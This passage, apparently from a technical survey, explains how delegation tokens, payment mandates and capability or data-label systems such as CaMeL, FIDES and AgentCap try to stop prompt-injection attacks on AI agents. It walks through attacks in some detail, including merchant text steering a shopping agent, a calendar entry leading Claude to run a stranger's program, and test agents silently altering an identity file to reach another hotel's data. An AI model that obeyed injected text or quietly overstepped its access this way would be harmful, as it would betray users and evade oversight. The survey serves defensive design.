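An operating system can record which program called which on one computer, but a request from a cloud agent crosses several computers. Evidence of the request's origin therefore has to travel with it, and the recipient must be able to check that evidence without trusting every machine along the way. A digital signature allows this because it shows who issued a record and whether anybody has changed it since.

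Developers are adapting two kinds of signed record for AI agents. A delegation token names a person and the program acting for that person. A mandate records what the person agreed to, such as a particular purchase.

### Exchanging one token for another

Delegation tokens build on *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard that lets a program trade a token it holds for one suited to its next request. Suppose a web application needs data from a separate storage service. It sends the user's token to an authorisation server, which checks it and issues a new one for the storage service. In the standard's example, the new token expires after one minute.

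The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the storage service cannot distinguish the application from the person, whereas a delegation token names both and shows the service that the application is acting with some of the person's rights. To get a delegation token, the application has to send one token for the person (the subject) and another for itself (the actor), because the person's token alone can get it only an impersonation token.

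Delegation is the better choice for an AI agent because it lets the service distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, much as Windows can when an agent has its own account. But the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to name both parties. The person's token can also list who may act for them, and the authorisation server can use this list to refuse any other program.

Later changes to the original token do not automatically apply to the new one. If the person withdraws the original, the new token may keep working until it expires, so Jones and colleagues suggest short lifetimes and narrow permissions. They also warn that if the authorisation server does not require programs to identify themselves, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

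### A token for a person, a cloud agent and a desktop client

Local tool servers do not normally require a delegation token with each request, but suppose the file server in the invoice example did. Maya asks for a summary of her invoices. The cloud agent holds a token that names Maya as the subject and itself as the actor. It sends this token to the desktop client with its request, and the client exchanges the token for one the file server will accept.

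| Field | Value in this example | What the file server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The employer's authorisation server | Which server issued the token |
| Audience | The file server | The token is for this server and no other |
| Subject | Maya | Whose rights the request uses |
| Scope | Read the invoices folder | What the token permits |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
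| Actor | The desktop client | Which program is acting for Maya now |
| Earlier actor, nested inside the actor field | The cloud agent | Which program acted for Maya before |

A longer chain adds more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

The file server may use the main fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow the request. It must not use the earlier actors, which are "informational only" under the standard. It can therefore refuse because Maya has no access to the folder or because it does not accept the desktop client, but not because the request passed through the cloud agent.

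Quire, the Android system, had the opposite rule and required every app in the call chain to have permission. Under token exchange, someone who distrusts a particular cloud agent has to rely on the authorisation server, which can apply its own policy before issuing the token.

The file server has some reason not to base decisions on the earlier actors. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note circulated on a mailing list, points out that the nested entries have no signatures of their own. The file server can check who issued the whole token, but it has to trust that issuer to have recorded each handover correctly.

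### Proposals for AI agents

Several groups have proposed extensions to OAuth to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after about six months unless renewed.

Two drafts would make the record of actors more consistent. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that the current standard allows nested actors without common rules for preserving, extending and checking the chain. They define six profiles, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it or the actor alone. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes one format for actors across several token types, with a way to state what type of entity each actor is.

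Other drafts concern requests that pass through many services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), which an IETF working group has adopted, describes a token that carries the identities of the user and the software through a series of calls within one trusted domain, such as a company's own systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts this token so that it keeps naming the original person and agent throughout. When one agent hands over to another, a token service issues a replacement that updates only a separate field about the agents' context. A service late in the chain could therefore still see who began the transaction, information that Jones and colleagues' standard puts in the innermost layer. The restriction to one trusted domain is a problem for personal computers, because a request to a desktop client usually crosses from the AI provider's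 systems to the user's.

The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) would have required the consent request to identify the specific agent, and the agent to prove its identity before it received a token. This resembles the per-client consent missing from the MCP proxy. The draft was last revised in August 2025 and expired in February 2026. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed combining existing extensions so that delegation across several agents would come with evidence of the user's consent.

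MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, covered earlier, relies on the employer's consent instead.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

A token that correctly lists every actor may still give each one more authority than it needs. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that recording a chain of delegation is different from narrowing it, and proposes using software outside the model to do both.

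In his design, each participant has a scope *S = (R, A, D, X)*. *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of actions it must not perform. When authority passes from one participant to the next, the software combines the two scopes:

*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The recipient keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but inherits every prohibition from either. Restricting permissions this way works like IPC Inspection on Android, but prohibiting combinations of actions is new. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email, but it can leak the documents if it sends email after reading them. Muruaga's software records the agent's actions during the session and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited combination.

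The software also limits how much damage a participant could do. An administrator gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and sets a total budget. A participant can reach only resources that are in its scope and whose score fits the remaining budget. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows when one participant hands a task to another, because the scope cannot widen and the remaining budget cannot increase. The proof requires each participant to inherit the amount that earlier participants have used. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh budget by handing its task to another agent.

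To test the design, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results do not depend on how well a model resists prompt injection. He ran 3,154 cases, many from existing collections of attacks on agents.

- In AgentDojo, one of these collections, the share of successful data thefts fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to 0%.
- The software blocked all 544 data thefts in another collection, InjecAgent.
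- A check against the task the user had declared reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The checks were fast, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds, but they also blocked some useful work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

The remaining attacks illustrate a limit that Muruaga acknowledges. If a task requires an agent to change records, the software can confirm that the agent is allowed to change them, but it cannot always tell whether the person wanted this particular change. His guarantee about combinations also depends on somebody having listed every dangerous combination in advance.

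#### Gaps in agent frameworks

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined whether popular software for building agents enforces such limits. It set eight requirements, including a traceable chain of delegation, authority that only narrows, tokens that are useless if stolen, and access decisions made outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none by default. MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules met one, the requirement for short-lived tokens, and partly met five. MCP had no rule for narrowing authority between agents and no complete log of actions.

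Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph, but they only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and for MCP they only read the specification. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the findings mean developers must add authorisation controls themselves.

Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only the new task and works only for the agent receiving it. The broker then checks every tool call. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

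The figure of 8,100 is just the size of the simulated environment, and Dantuluri and Sundi rightly put more weight on the finding that the broker's limit does not grow with it. A stolen token still works if the thief can also pass as the agent it belongs to. The two researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker.

Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies needs a qualification. They define the problem as an agent using authority it legitimately holds for an attacker's purpose, but the broker enforces only the limits of that authority. It stops an attacker who wants something outside the agent's task, but allows any action the attacker wants that the task already permits.

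### What a person signs in AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for AI agents that shop in September 2025. The protocol is meant to let a merchant or payment company verify that a person agreed to a purchase. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance says that members from Mastercard and Visa chair its working group on payments.

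AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the person is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much they will pay, to whom and how, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each Payment Mandate contains a hash of the merchant's offer, a short value that changes if the offer changes, so a thief cannot use the mandate to pay for something else.

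When the person is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The shopping agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs an offer with the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen or application that shows them to the person.
3. The person confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
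4. The provider of the person's card or account checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its current offer, and the payment goes through.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant and the payment companies may use one to communicate, but they have to check mandates with conventional code.

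#### Limits for an absent person

If the person will be away, they can approve "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits on the items, merchants, amount, payment method and dates, and on how often the agent may pay. In its example, the mandates specify a limited-edition shoe in one size, a single merchant and a maximum of $200, and expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoe for $199 and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the limits.

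An open mandate contains the agent's public key, which others use to verify the agent's signature, so another program that copies the mandate cannot use it. The agent should show each company only the limits that company needs to check. For example, the merchant need not learn which other shops the person approved. A company that does not recognise a limit must treat it as not met, and can then ask for the person to return and approve the order directly.

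#### What each signature proves

| Signed record | Signer | What the signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The offer | The merchant | The merchant offered these items at this price |
| Closed mandates, person present | The person's credential or the agent's provider | The person approved this purchase on a trusted surface |
| Open mandates | The person's credential or the agent's provider | The person approved these limits for an agent with this key |
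| Closed mandates, person absent | The agent | The agent with this key chose this purchase |
| The receipts | The merchant and the payment processor | They accepted or rejected the mandates |

The second and third rows depend on whose key signs. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets the company that supplies the agent also run the trusted surface and sign with its own key. The signature then proves that the company reported the person's approval. This is simpler because the person needs no digital credential, but the merchant has to trust every such company to have asked the person properly. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing its signing key.

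A signature does not prove that the agent chose well. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage. In the shoe example, an attacker who controls the agent can only buy the specified shoe, for at most $200. If the person had approved any shoes from any merchant, the attacker could send the money to a shop of their choice.

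AP2 relies partly on the agent itself to prevent the same approval from being spent twice. The agent is not supposed to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but a compromised agent could ignore that rule. The protocol allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to.

### Whispers of Wealth

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an earlier version of AP2, in which the person approved separate mandates for their general intent, the shopping cart and the payment. They built a shopping system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions.

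| Condition | Result in ten trials |
|---|---|
| Ordinary product descriptions | No unsuitable product came first |
| A merchant's description contained instructions to the agent | The merchant's product came first in all ten |
| A user tried to obtain other people's stored details | The system revealed another user's data in two |

In six trials, the merchant's product came first even though it clearly contradicted the user's stated preferences. The signatures remained valid throughout because the agent chose before anyone signed.

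The samples are small. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two in ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues also measured the product's ranking, not whether people bought it. In the version they tested, the user had to approve the cart. A user who had named a brand might notice the wrong one, but someone with no firm preference probably would not notice a problem, since the cart would accurately describe a product the agent had recommended for bad reasons.

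The data leak is a different problem. An agent with access to two users' information accepted a false claim about identity and gave one user the other's information. This is a confused deputy even under Siu and colleagues' narrow definition. A purchase mandate could not have prevented the leak, because the user never needed to buy anything. The current version of AP2 requires conventional code for the checks that AP2 itself defines, so it might prevent a similar leak, but Debi and colleagues did not test that version.

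### Identity and agreement in the calendar attack

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that fraud investigators and regulators examining an agent's purchase will ask what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. A delegation token's scope shows what the agent was allowed to do, but the token identifies the user without recording what they asked for. A mandate is meant to show all three.

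The calendar attack shows the difference between the two records, because the right person was signed in but a stranger wrote the instructions. Suppose Desktop Commander, the extension that ran the stranger's program, had required a delegation token. The token would have named the calendar's owner as the subject, Claude Desktop as the actor and the cloud agent as an earlier actor. Every field would have been accurate, and Desktop Commander would have accepted the token if its scope included running commands.

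The token would not have named the stranger, who never held any authority. The stranger's text reached Claude through a calendar connector that the owner had authorised. In the terms used by Surapani and colleagues, a delegation token records who passed authority to whom, and the stranger belongs in a separate record of where content came from.

A narrower scope could still have stopped the attack. If the token for this task had covered only the calendar, Desktop Commander would have refused the command. Muruaga's software could also have refused it if an administrator had prohibited running commands after reading the calendar. But the owner had vaguely asked Claude to deal with the latest events, so somebody would have had to decide which tools that request covered.

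#### A mandate for one command

AP2's mandates cover only payments, but AP2 suggests that the same model could apply to other actions and lets developers define new kinds of mandate. Desktop Commander could require a mandate for each exact command before running it. A trusted surface would then show the owner a request to download and run a program in the middle of a task about their calendar. The owner would have good reason to refuse, and without their approval Desktop Commander would receive no valid mandate.

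An ordinary approval prompt would give the owner the same chance to refuse, but the client application currently handles that prompt, and Desktop Commander has to trust the application. With a mandate, Desktop Commander could check the approval itself. It could also reject an approval that was given for another command or had already been used, which would address the general approvals that LayerX found in Claude in Chrome.

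As with Dispatch, the approval would have to come from somewhere the requesting program could not control, such as the person's phone. AP2 bans language models from the trusted surface, but that would not be enough, because the extension that answered Dispatch's prompts was conventional code.

The mandate would also need to cover the program as well as the command that downloads it. Otherwise, the stranger could replace the file after the owner approved the command. AP2 avoids the equivalent problem by including a hash of the merchant's offer, and a mandate for a command could likewise include a hash of the program.

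#### Approving limits in advance

Few people would want to approve every command in a long task, so they would need something like an open mandate. A merchant's software can easily check whether a $199 purchase is within a $200 spending limit, but it is much harder to write a rule that permits whatever commands a calendar task needs. A list of permitted actions, such as accepting invitations and moving meetings, would be easier to check and would exclude the stranger's program. But it would also prevent Claude from doing anything useful that the owner had not thought to list.

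It also matters when the limits are drafted, because in AP2 the agent drafts the mandate that the person signs. If Claude had drafted them after reading the event, the stranger's text could have influenced them, and the owner might have approved a permission to install software because it looked like a routine part of the task. It would be safer for Claude to draft the limits from the owner's request alone, before opening the calendar. The stranger could then influence only Claude's choices within those limits, for example by persuading it to accept a meeting that the owner would have declined.

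## Capabilities and data labels inside AI agents

Limits that a person approves in advance work only if a program enforces them, and the model is a poor choice for this because it is exposed to text from strangers. Several research groups therefore use conventional code to decide whether to allow each action the model proposes. The code does not rely on the model to track who requested the action.

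### Why the model's judgement cannot be a premise

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for this. It calls a deputy stochastic, or partly random, if it meets three conditions. First, the deputy has authority over more resources than the current request needs and chooses which to use. Second, its choices aren't guaranteed to be correct and may differ for the same input. Third, it receives instructions and data through one channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the person it serves to direct it. A language model that calls tools meets all three conditions.

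The code of Hardy's compiler fixed the purpose of each file it wrote, and a programmer could check that purpose by reading the code. Nobody can check a model that way, and testing is a weak substitute because a model that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. Baig and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls everything the model does. They conclude that designers should keep authority out of the model's reach, so that safety doesn't depend on its choices.

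### Taking the customer's identity from the credential

Baig and two co-authors work for a company whose software stores many hotels' records in one database. Normally, a program requesting a list of reservations specifies the hotel, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel's records. This is safe when the program's code determines the hotel, but when a model fills in the name, text in a guest's note can influence it, and the check passes for any hotel whose records the user may see.

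The design removes the hotel field from the tools. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential, discards any identity supplied elsewhere in the request, and applies the limit to every database query. The limit must also cover linked tables. For one link between tables, 15.72% of the rows pointed to another hotel's record, often for a returning guest, so a query limited only in the main table would have revealed names and phone numbers.

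The researchers tested the idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user's credential covered three hotels, but the current task concerned only one. In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures as part of an ordinary-sounding comparison.

| Design of the tool | Trials with this request | Agents that visibly tried to get the data | Trials that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
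| The model names the hotel, and the server checks the user's entitlement | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The same, with a written instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| The tool has no hotel field | 56 | 24 | 12 |

The 26 disclosures in the first row are debatable failures, since the user asked for records that the credential covered. The trials with malicious instructions, placed in a fake system message or a guest's note, are better evidence. The ordinary tool disclosed another hotel's data in 46 of these 132 trials, while the same attacks failed in all 108 trials of the other two designs.

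The written instruction worked every time, but that result depends on how particular models behave. With the ordinary tool, Claude and three GPT-5.6 models resisted every malicious instruction, while an older GPT model obeyed half of them and Gemini obeyed three-quarters. A company that changed models could get a very different failure rate without changing its own code.

All 12 disclosures in the last row happened outside the tool. The test system kept the current hotel's identity in an unprotected file, and agents that could run commands altered the file or substituted another without telling the user. In the company's real system, the identity is in a signed credential, which an agent cannot forge. That system's server rejected all seven kinds of false or missing credential the researchers tried, though they did not test whether it accepts a valid one.

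Some agents also used a session file from another trial, so the log attributed their actions to that trial. A log that identifies callers by their credentials will record the wrong caller whenever one program uses another program's credentials.

Baig and colleagues guarantee only that an agent stays within the hotels its user is allowed to see, which is narrower than the experiment may suggest. The agent isn't confined to the hotel the user is working on, so a manager responsible for thirty hotels could still lose data from all thirty.

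Their approach also needs a credential that defines in advance which actions are allowed. It would not have helped with Desktop Commander, because no credential can specify which command the calendar's owner will want next.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

If a tool must accept such values from the model, some other program has to check them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), the researcher separates permission to use a tool from permission to make this call with these values. An agent may be allowed to issue refunds, for example, but not this refund to this account. (His "capability gate" is a list of available tools, not a set of capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

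One review of published versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents found that all of them let developers choose which tools an agent can use. None checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised, so they accepted a correctly formatted account number even if nobody had authorised it. Developers can add this check, and Stripe's remote server may make its own checks, which could not be examined.

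The list of tools can also grow without anyone planning it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that a client application connected to several MCP servers offers the model all their tools together, which made the calendar attack possible.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call just before the tool runs. It refuses calls to tools not in its policy, values not on an approved list, and payments above a ceiling. Some tools also require a key that prevents the same action from running twice. The policy must come from people or systems that the model cannot influence, because otherwise an attacker could change the policy along with the request.

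ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that tried again after receiving ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work. An early version had a bug that let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. Conventional code can fail too, but a programmer can find and permanently fix such a fault.

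ScopeGate has the same limit as Muruaga's software. If an agent is allowed to pay two suppliers, a stranger's text could still redirect a payment from one to the other.

### How AgentCap issues and withdraws a capability

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, add a check on where a value came from. Their system sits between the agent and its MCP servers and issues a new capability for each approved request:

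1. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine makes seven checks. It confirms, for example, that the policy allows this purpose, that the agent has taken any required earlier steps, and that the request would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.
3. If every check succeeds, the engine signs a capability for this agent, session, action and resource. In a sample banking policy, the capability lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.
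4. A separate gateway verifies the signature, expiry, remaining uses and revocation status, then forwards the call.

The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model writes it. The check on sources is more useful. When a policy marks a payment's recipient as a protected value, AgentCap refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted text but allows one the person named. If the policy had protected Desktop Commander's commands in this way, AgentCap would have refused the command in the calendar entry.

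An agent can pass a narrower capability for the same action and resource to another agent in the same session. The new capability cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original, and it must permit fewer further handovers. Each handover has its own signature, unlike the nested actors in a delegation token, and the gateway checks the whole chain of handovers.

AgentCap also withdraws capabilities from agents that misbehave. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after two such calls and all permissions after three.

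Attackers could use this to disrupt legitimate work. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, and one refused call reduces the score to about 0.56. Each normal call then closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need about 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial succeeded, so the problem may be rarer than it appears from these numbers.

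AgentCap was tested on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which Muruaga also used. Each pair of figures gives the result without AgentCap and then with it.

| Test and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
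| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

AgentCap reduced performance only slightly on AgentDojo but noticeably more on InjecAgent. Each test ran once, so small differences may be chance. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only changed what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used values the policy did not protect or untrusted fields it did not label.

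### CaMeL: a plan from the request and a label on every value

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies labels more thoroughly. It extends an earlier idea by Simon Willison, who explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025).

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads the person's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never sees the contents of emails or files. The quarantined model extracts information from that material but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that a conventional program called an interpreter carries out the plan and makes the tool calls. The interpreter labels every value with its source and checks the labels against a policy before each call. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", although they describe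 data and do not grant access.

Suppose Maya asks an agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The latest email is from a stranger who gives his own address as Bob's.

| Step in the plan | Result | Label | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | The stranger's message | Untrusted | Allowed, because reading email is always permitted |
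| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | The stranger's address | Untrusted, because it came from the message | None, because this model has no tools |
| Send the reminder to that address | Nothing sent | Reminder trusted, recipient untrusted | Refused, because the recipient must be trusted |

The stranger could change the address but not add a step to the plan. Willison's original design also kept the two models apart, but it had no labels, so it would have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL can ask Maya to approve an unknown address instead of refusing outright. If she had typed the address herself or already listed it as trusted, CaMeL would send the reminder without asking.

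The policy does not determine whose address it is, so CaMeL would also stop the reminder if Bob really had written from a new address. Maya would then have to confirm it.

This arrangement could suit personal computers, because extracting an address is easier than planning a task. Willison notes that a small quarantined model could run on the person's machine, while the privileged model runs in the cloud and receives only the request. The cloud provider would not receive the person's email.

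CaMeL also assumes that the request came from the user. If a browser extension forged the request, as in the attacks on Claude in Chrome and Dispatch, CaMeL would base its plan on the attacker's words and treat a recipient named in them as trusted.

### FIDES: labels for an agent that plans as it goes

CaMeL's privileged model must write a program before it sees any results. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), instead lets the model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool, or have an isolated model read the data, without seeing the text.

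Each value has two labels. One records whether the value is trusted, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other can list who may read the value. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES then enforces two kinds of rule:

- An action with consequences must not depend on untrusted data.
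- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Developers can make exceptions for particular fields. For an email, they might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. Under that policy, FIDES would also block the stranger's address in Maya's example.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules. Both figures exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when it was not under attack.

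| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data let the agent complete some tasks that the rules had blocked, but FIDES still completed an average of only 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored values. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, and the rules turned off, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of an ordinary agent. Current models are much stronger than either and would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still could not complete tasks that the rules forbid.

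Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. The announcement's example resembles the GitHub attack of May 2025, in which a stranger's issue led Claude to publish private information. With FIDES, the agent could still read a private file after reading the issue. But FIDES would then apply a "private" label to everything the agent had read, and the tool that posts public comments would not run.

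### When the next step depends on untrusted text

The owner in the calendar attack asked Claude to deal with the latest events. No program can fully plan that task in advance, because the right action depends on what the events contain. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

FIDES can handle some of them by restricting the answer that the isolated model returns. If a person asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the isolated model can answer only yes or no on whether there is a request. A stranger could make it give the wrong answer but could not use that answer to send new instructions. The isolated model could also choose from a short list that includes scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message but not running a program. The stranger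 might still choose the time of the meeting and who attends. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.

Restricting the answer does not help when the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test of CaMeL on a banking task that asked it to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policy checks off, the privileged model, working only from the user's request, twice wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, including the attacker's.

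Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can endorse untrusted data, much as Rajani and colleagues let programmers endorse a block of code. Randori's model selects which data to endorse when it writes the plan, before it receives any untrusted text. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs ended in a successful attack. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

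Labels probably could not have prevented the change to the bill. The file was correctly labeled as untrusted, but the user's request required the agent to act on it anyway. Detecting the change would have required a person who knew what the bill should say, or an independent record of it.

### The cost in completed tasks and computing

When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, its policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but they also prevented much of the ordinary work. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 ordinary runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Randori completed 36 with its protections on. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the difference between Randori's 36 and CaMeL's 32 could easily be due to chance.

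Endorsement accounts for part of Randori's advantage. Without it, Randori's score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 runs to 30.

CaMeL also requires more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

Less capable models also struggle to write the programs CaMeL needs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 downloadable models, most of them small enough for a personal computer. With one model, 68% of CaMeL's runs never produced a working program. The table covers 13,935 attacks on each defence.

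| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite, their own system, requires less of the model. Before reading any untrusted text, the model lists every action that would change something. Conventional code then allows an action only if the person's request exactly states each important value, such as the recipient or the amount. In Maya's example, CapLite would refuse any address she had not typed. It does not restrict the wording of messages, so a stranger could still influence what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

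CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, but the unprotected agent completed far more than either. When there was no attack, the model had left a necessary action out of its plan in 43% of CapLite's failures. Stronger models should plan better, but CapLite's plans also cannot repeat a step for each item in a list or choose different steps depending on what the agent finds.

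### Writing the rules

Somebody has to decide which sources are trustworthy and which values each tool must protect. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users would have to write and maintain these policies. This worries Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and still finds it hard to set permissions on Amazon's cloud service.

Mistakes are easy to make even in a small policy. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required an earlier permission that another rule excluded. The program can also warn that an agent could have both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out at the same time, but it cannot detect whether the policy's author has trusted the wrong source.

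Progent saves people this work by having the agent's own model write the policy for each task. In tests by Xu and colleagues, these policies let attacks through on 14 of 15 models and blocked many legitimate actions. This supports Baig and colleagues' argument, since a policy written by the model is only as reliable as the model.

CapLite derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. A tool whose name begins with "get" or "search" probably only reads, while one beginning with "send" or "pay" has consequences. If CapLite does not recognise the verb, it refuses the call. This takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to describe their tools honestly. CaMeL needs better descriptions too, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends it to several agents. Since the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results, developers have to document the format of each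 tool's output. That is a modest task for one set of tools, but people who install local servers from many developers cannot count on all of them to do it.

### Approval requests

When a rule blocks a useful action, the software can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL's developers warn of "user fatigue", in which people are asked so often that they approve everything. Invariant Labs suspected that many Claude Desktop users had already reached that point.

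CapLite asks for confirmation when an important value appears only in a tool's result. Nobody answered these requests in Xu and colleagues' tests, and the unanswered requests accounted for 8–12% of CapLite's failures. Even a person who answered every one correctly would have prevented only a small share of the failures.

Labels could make the remaining approval prompts more useful. An ordinary prompt might ask Maya whether to send an email. A program with labels could also show her that the recipient's address came from a stranger's message and that she has never written to it, which would give her a reason to check before approving. Microsoft's version identifies only the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft describes its approvals as coarse and has asked developers how to explain them better.

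### Where labels disappear

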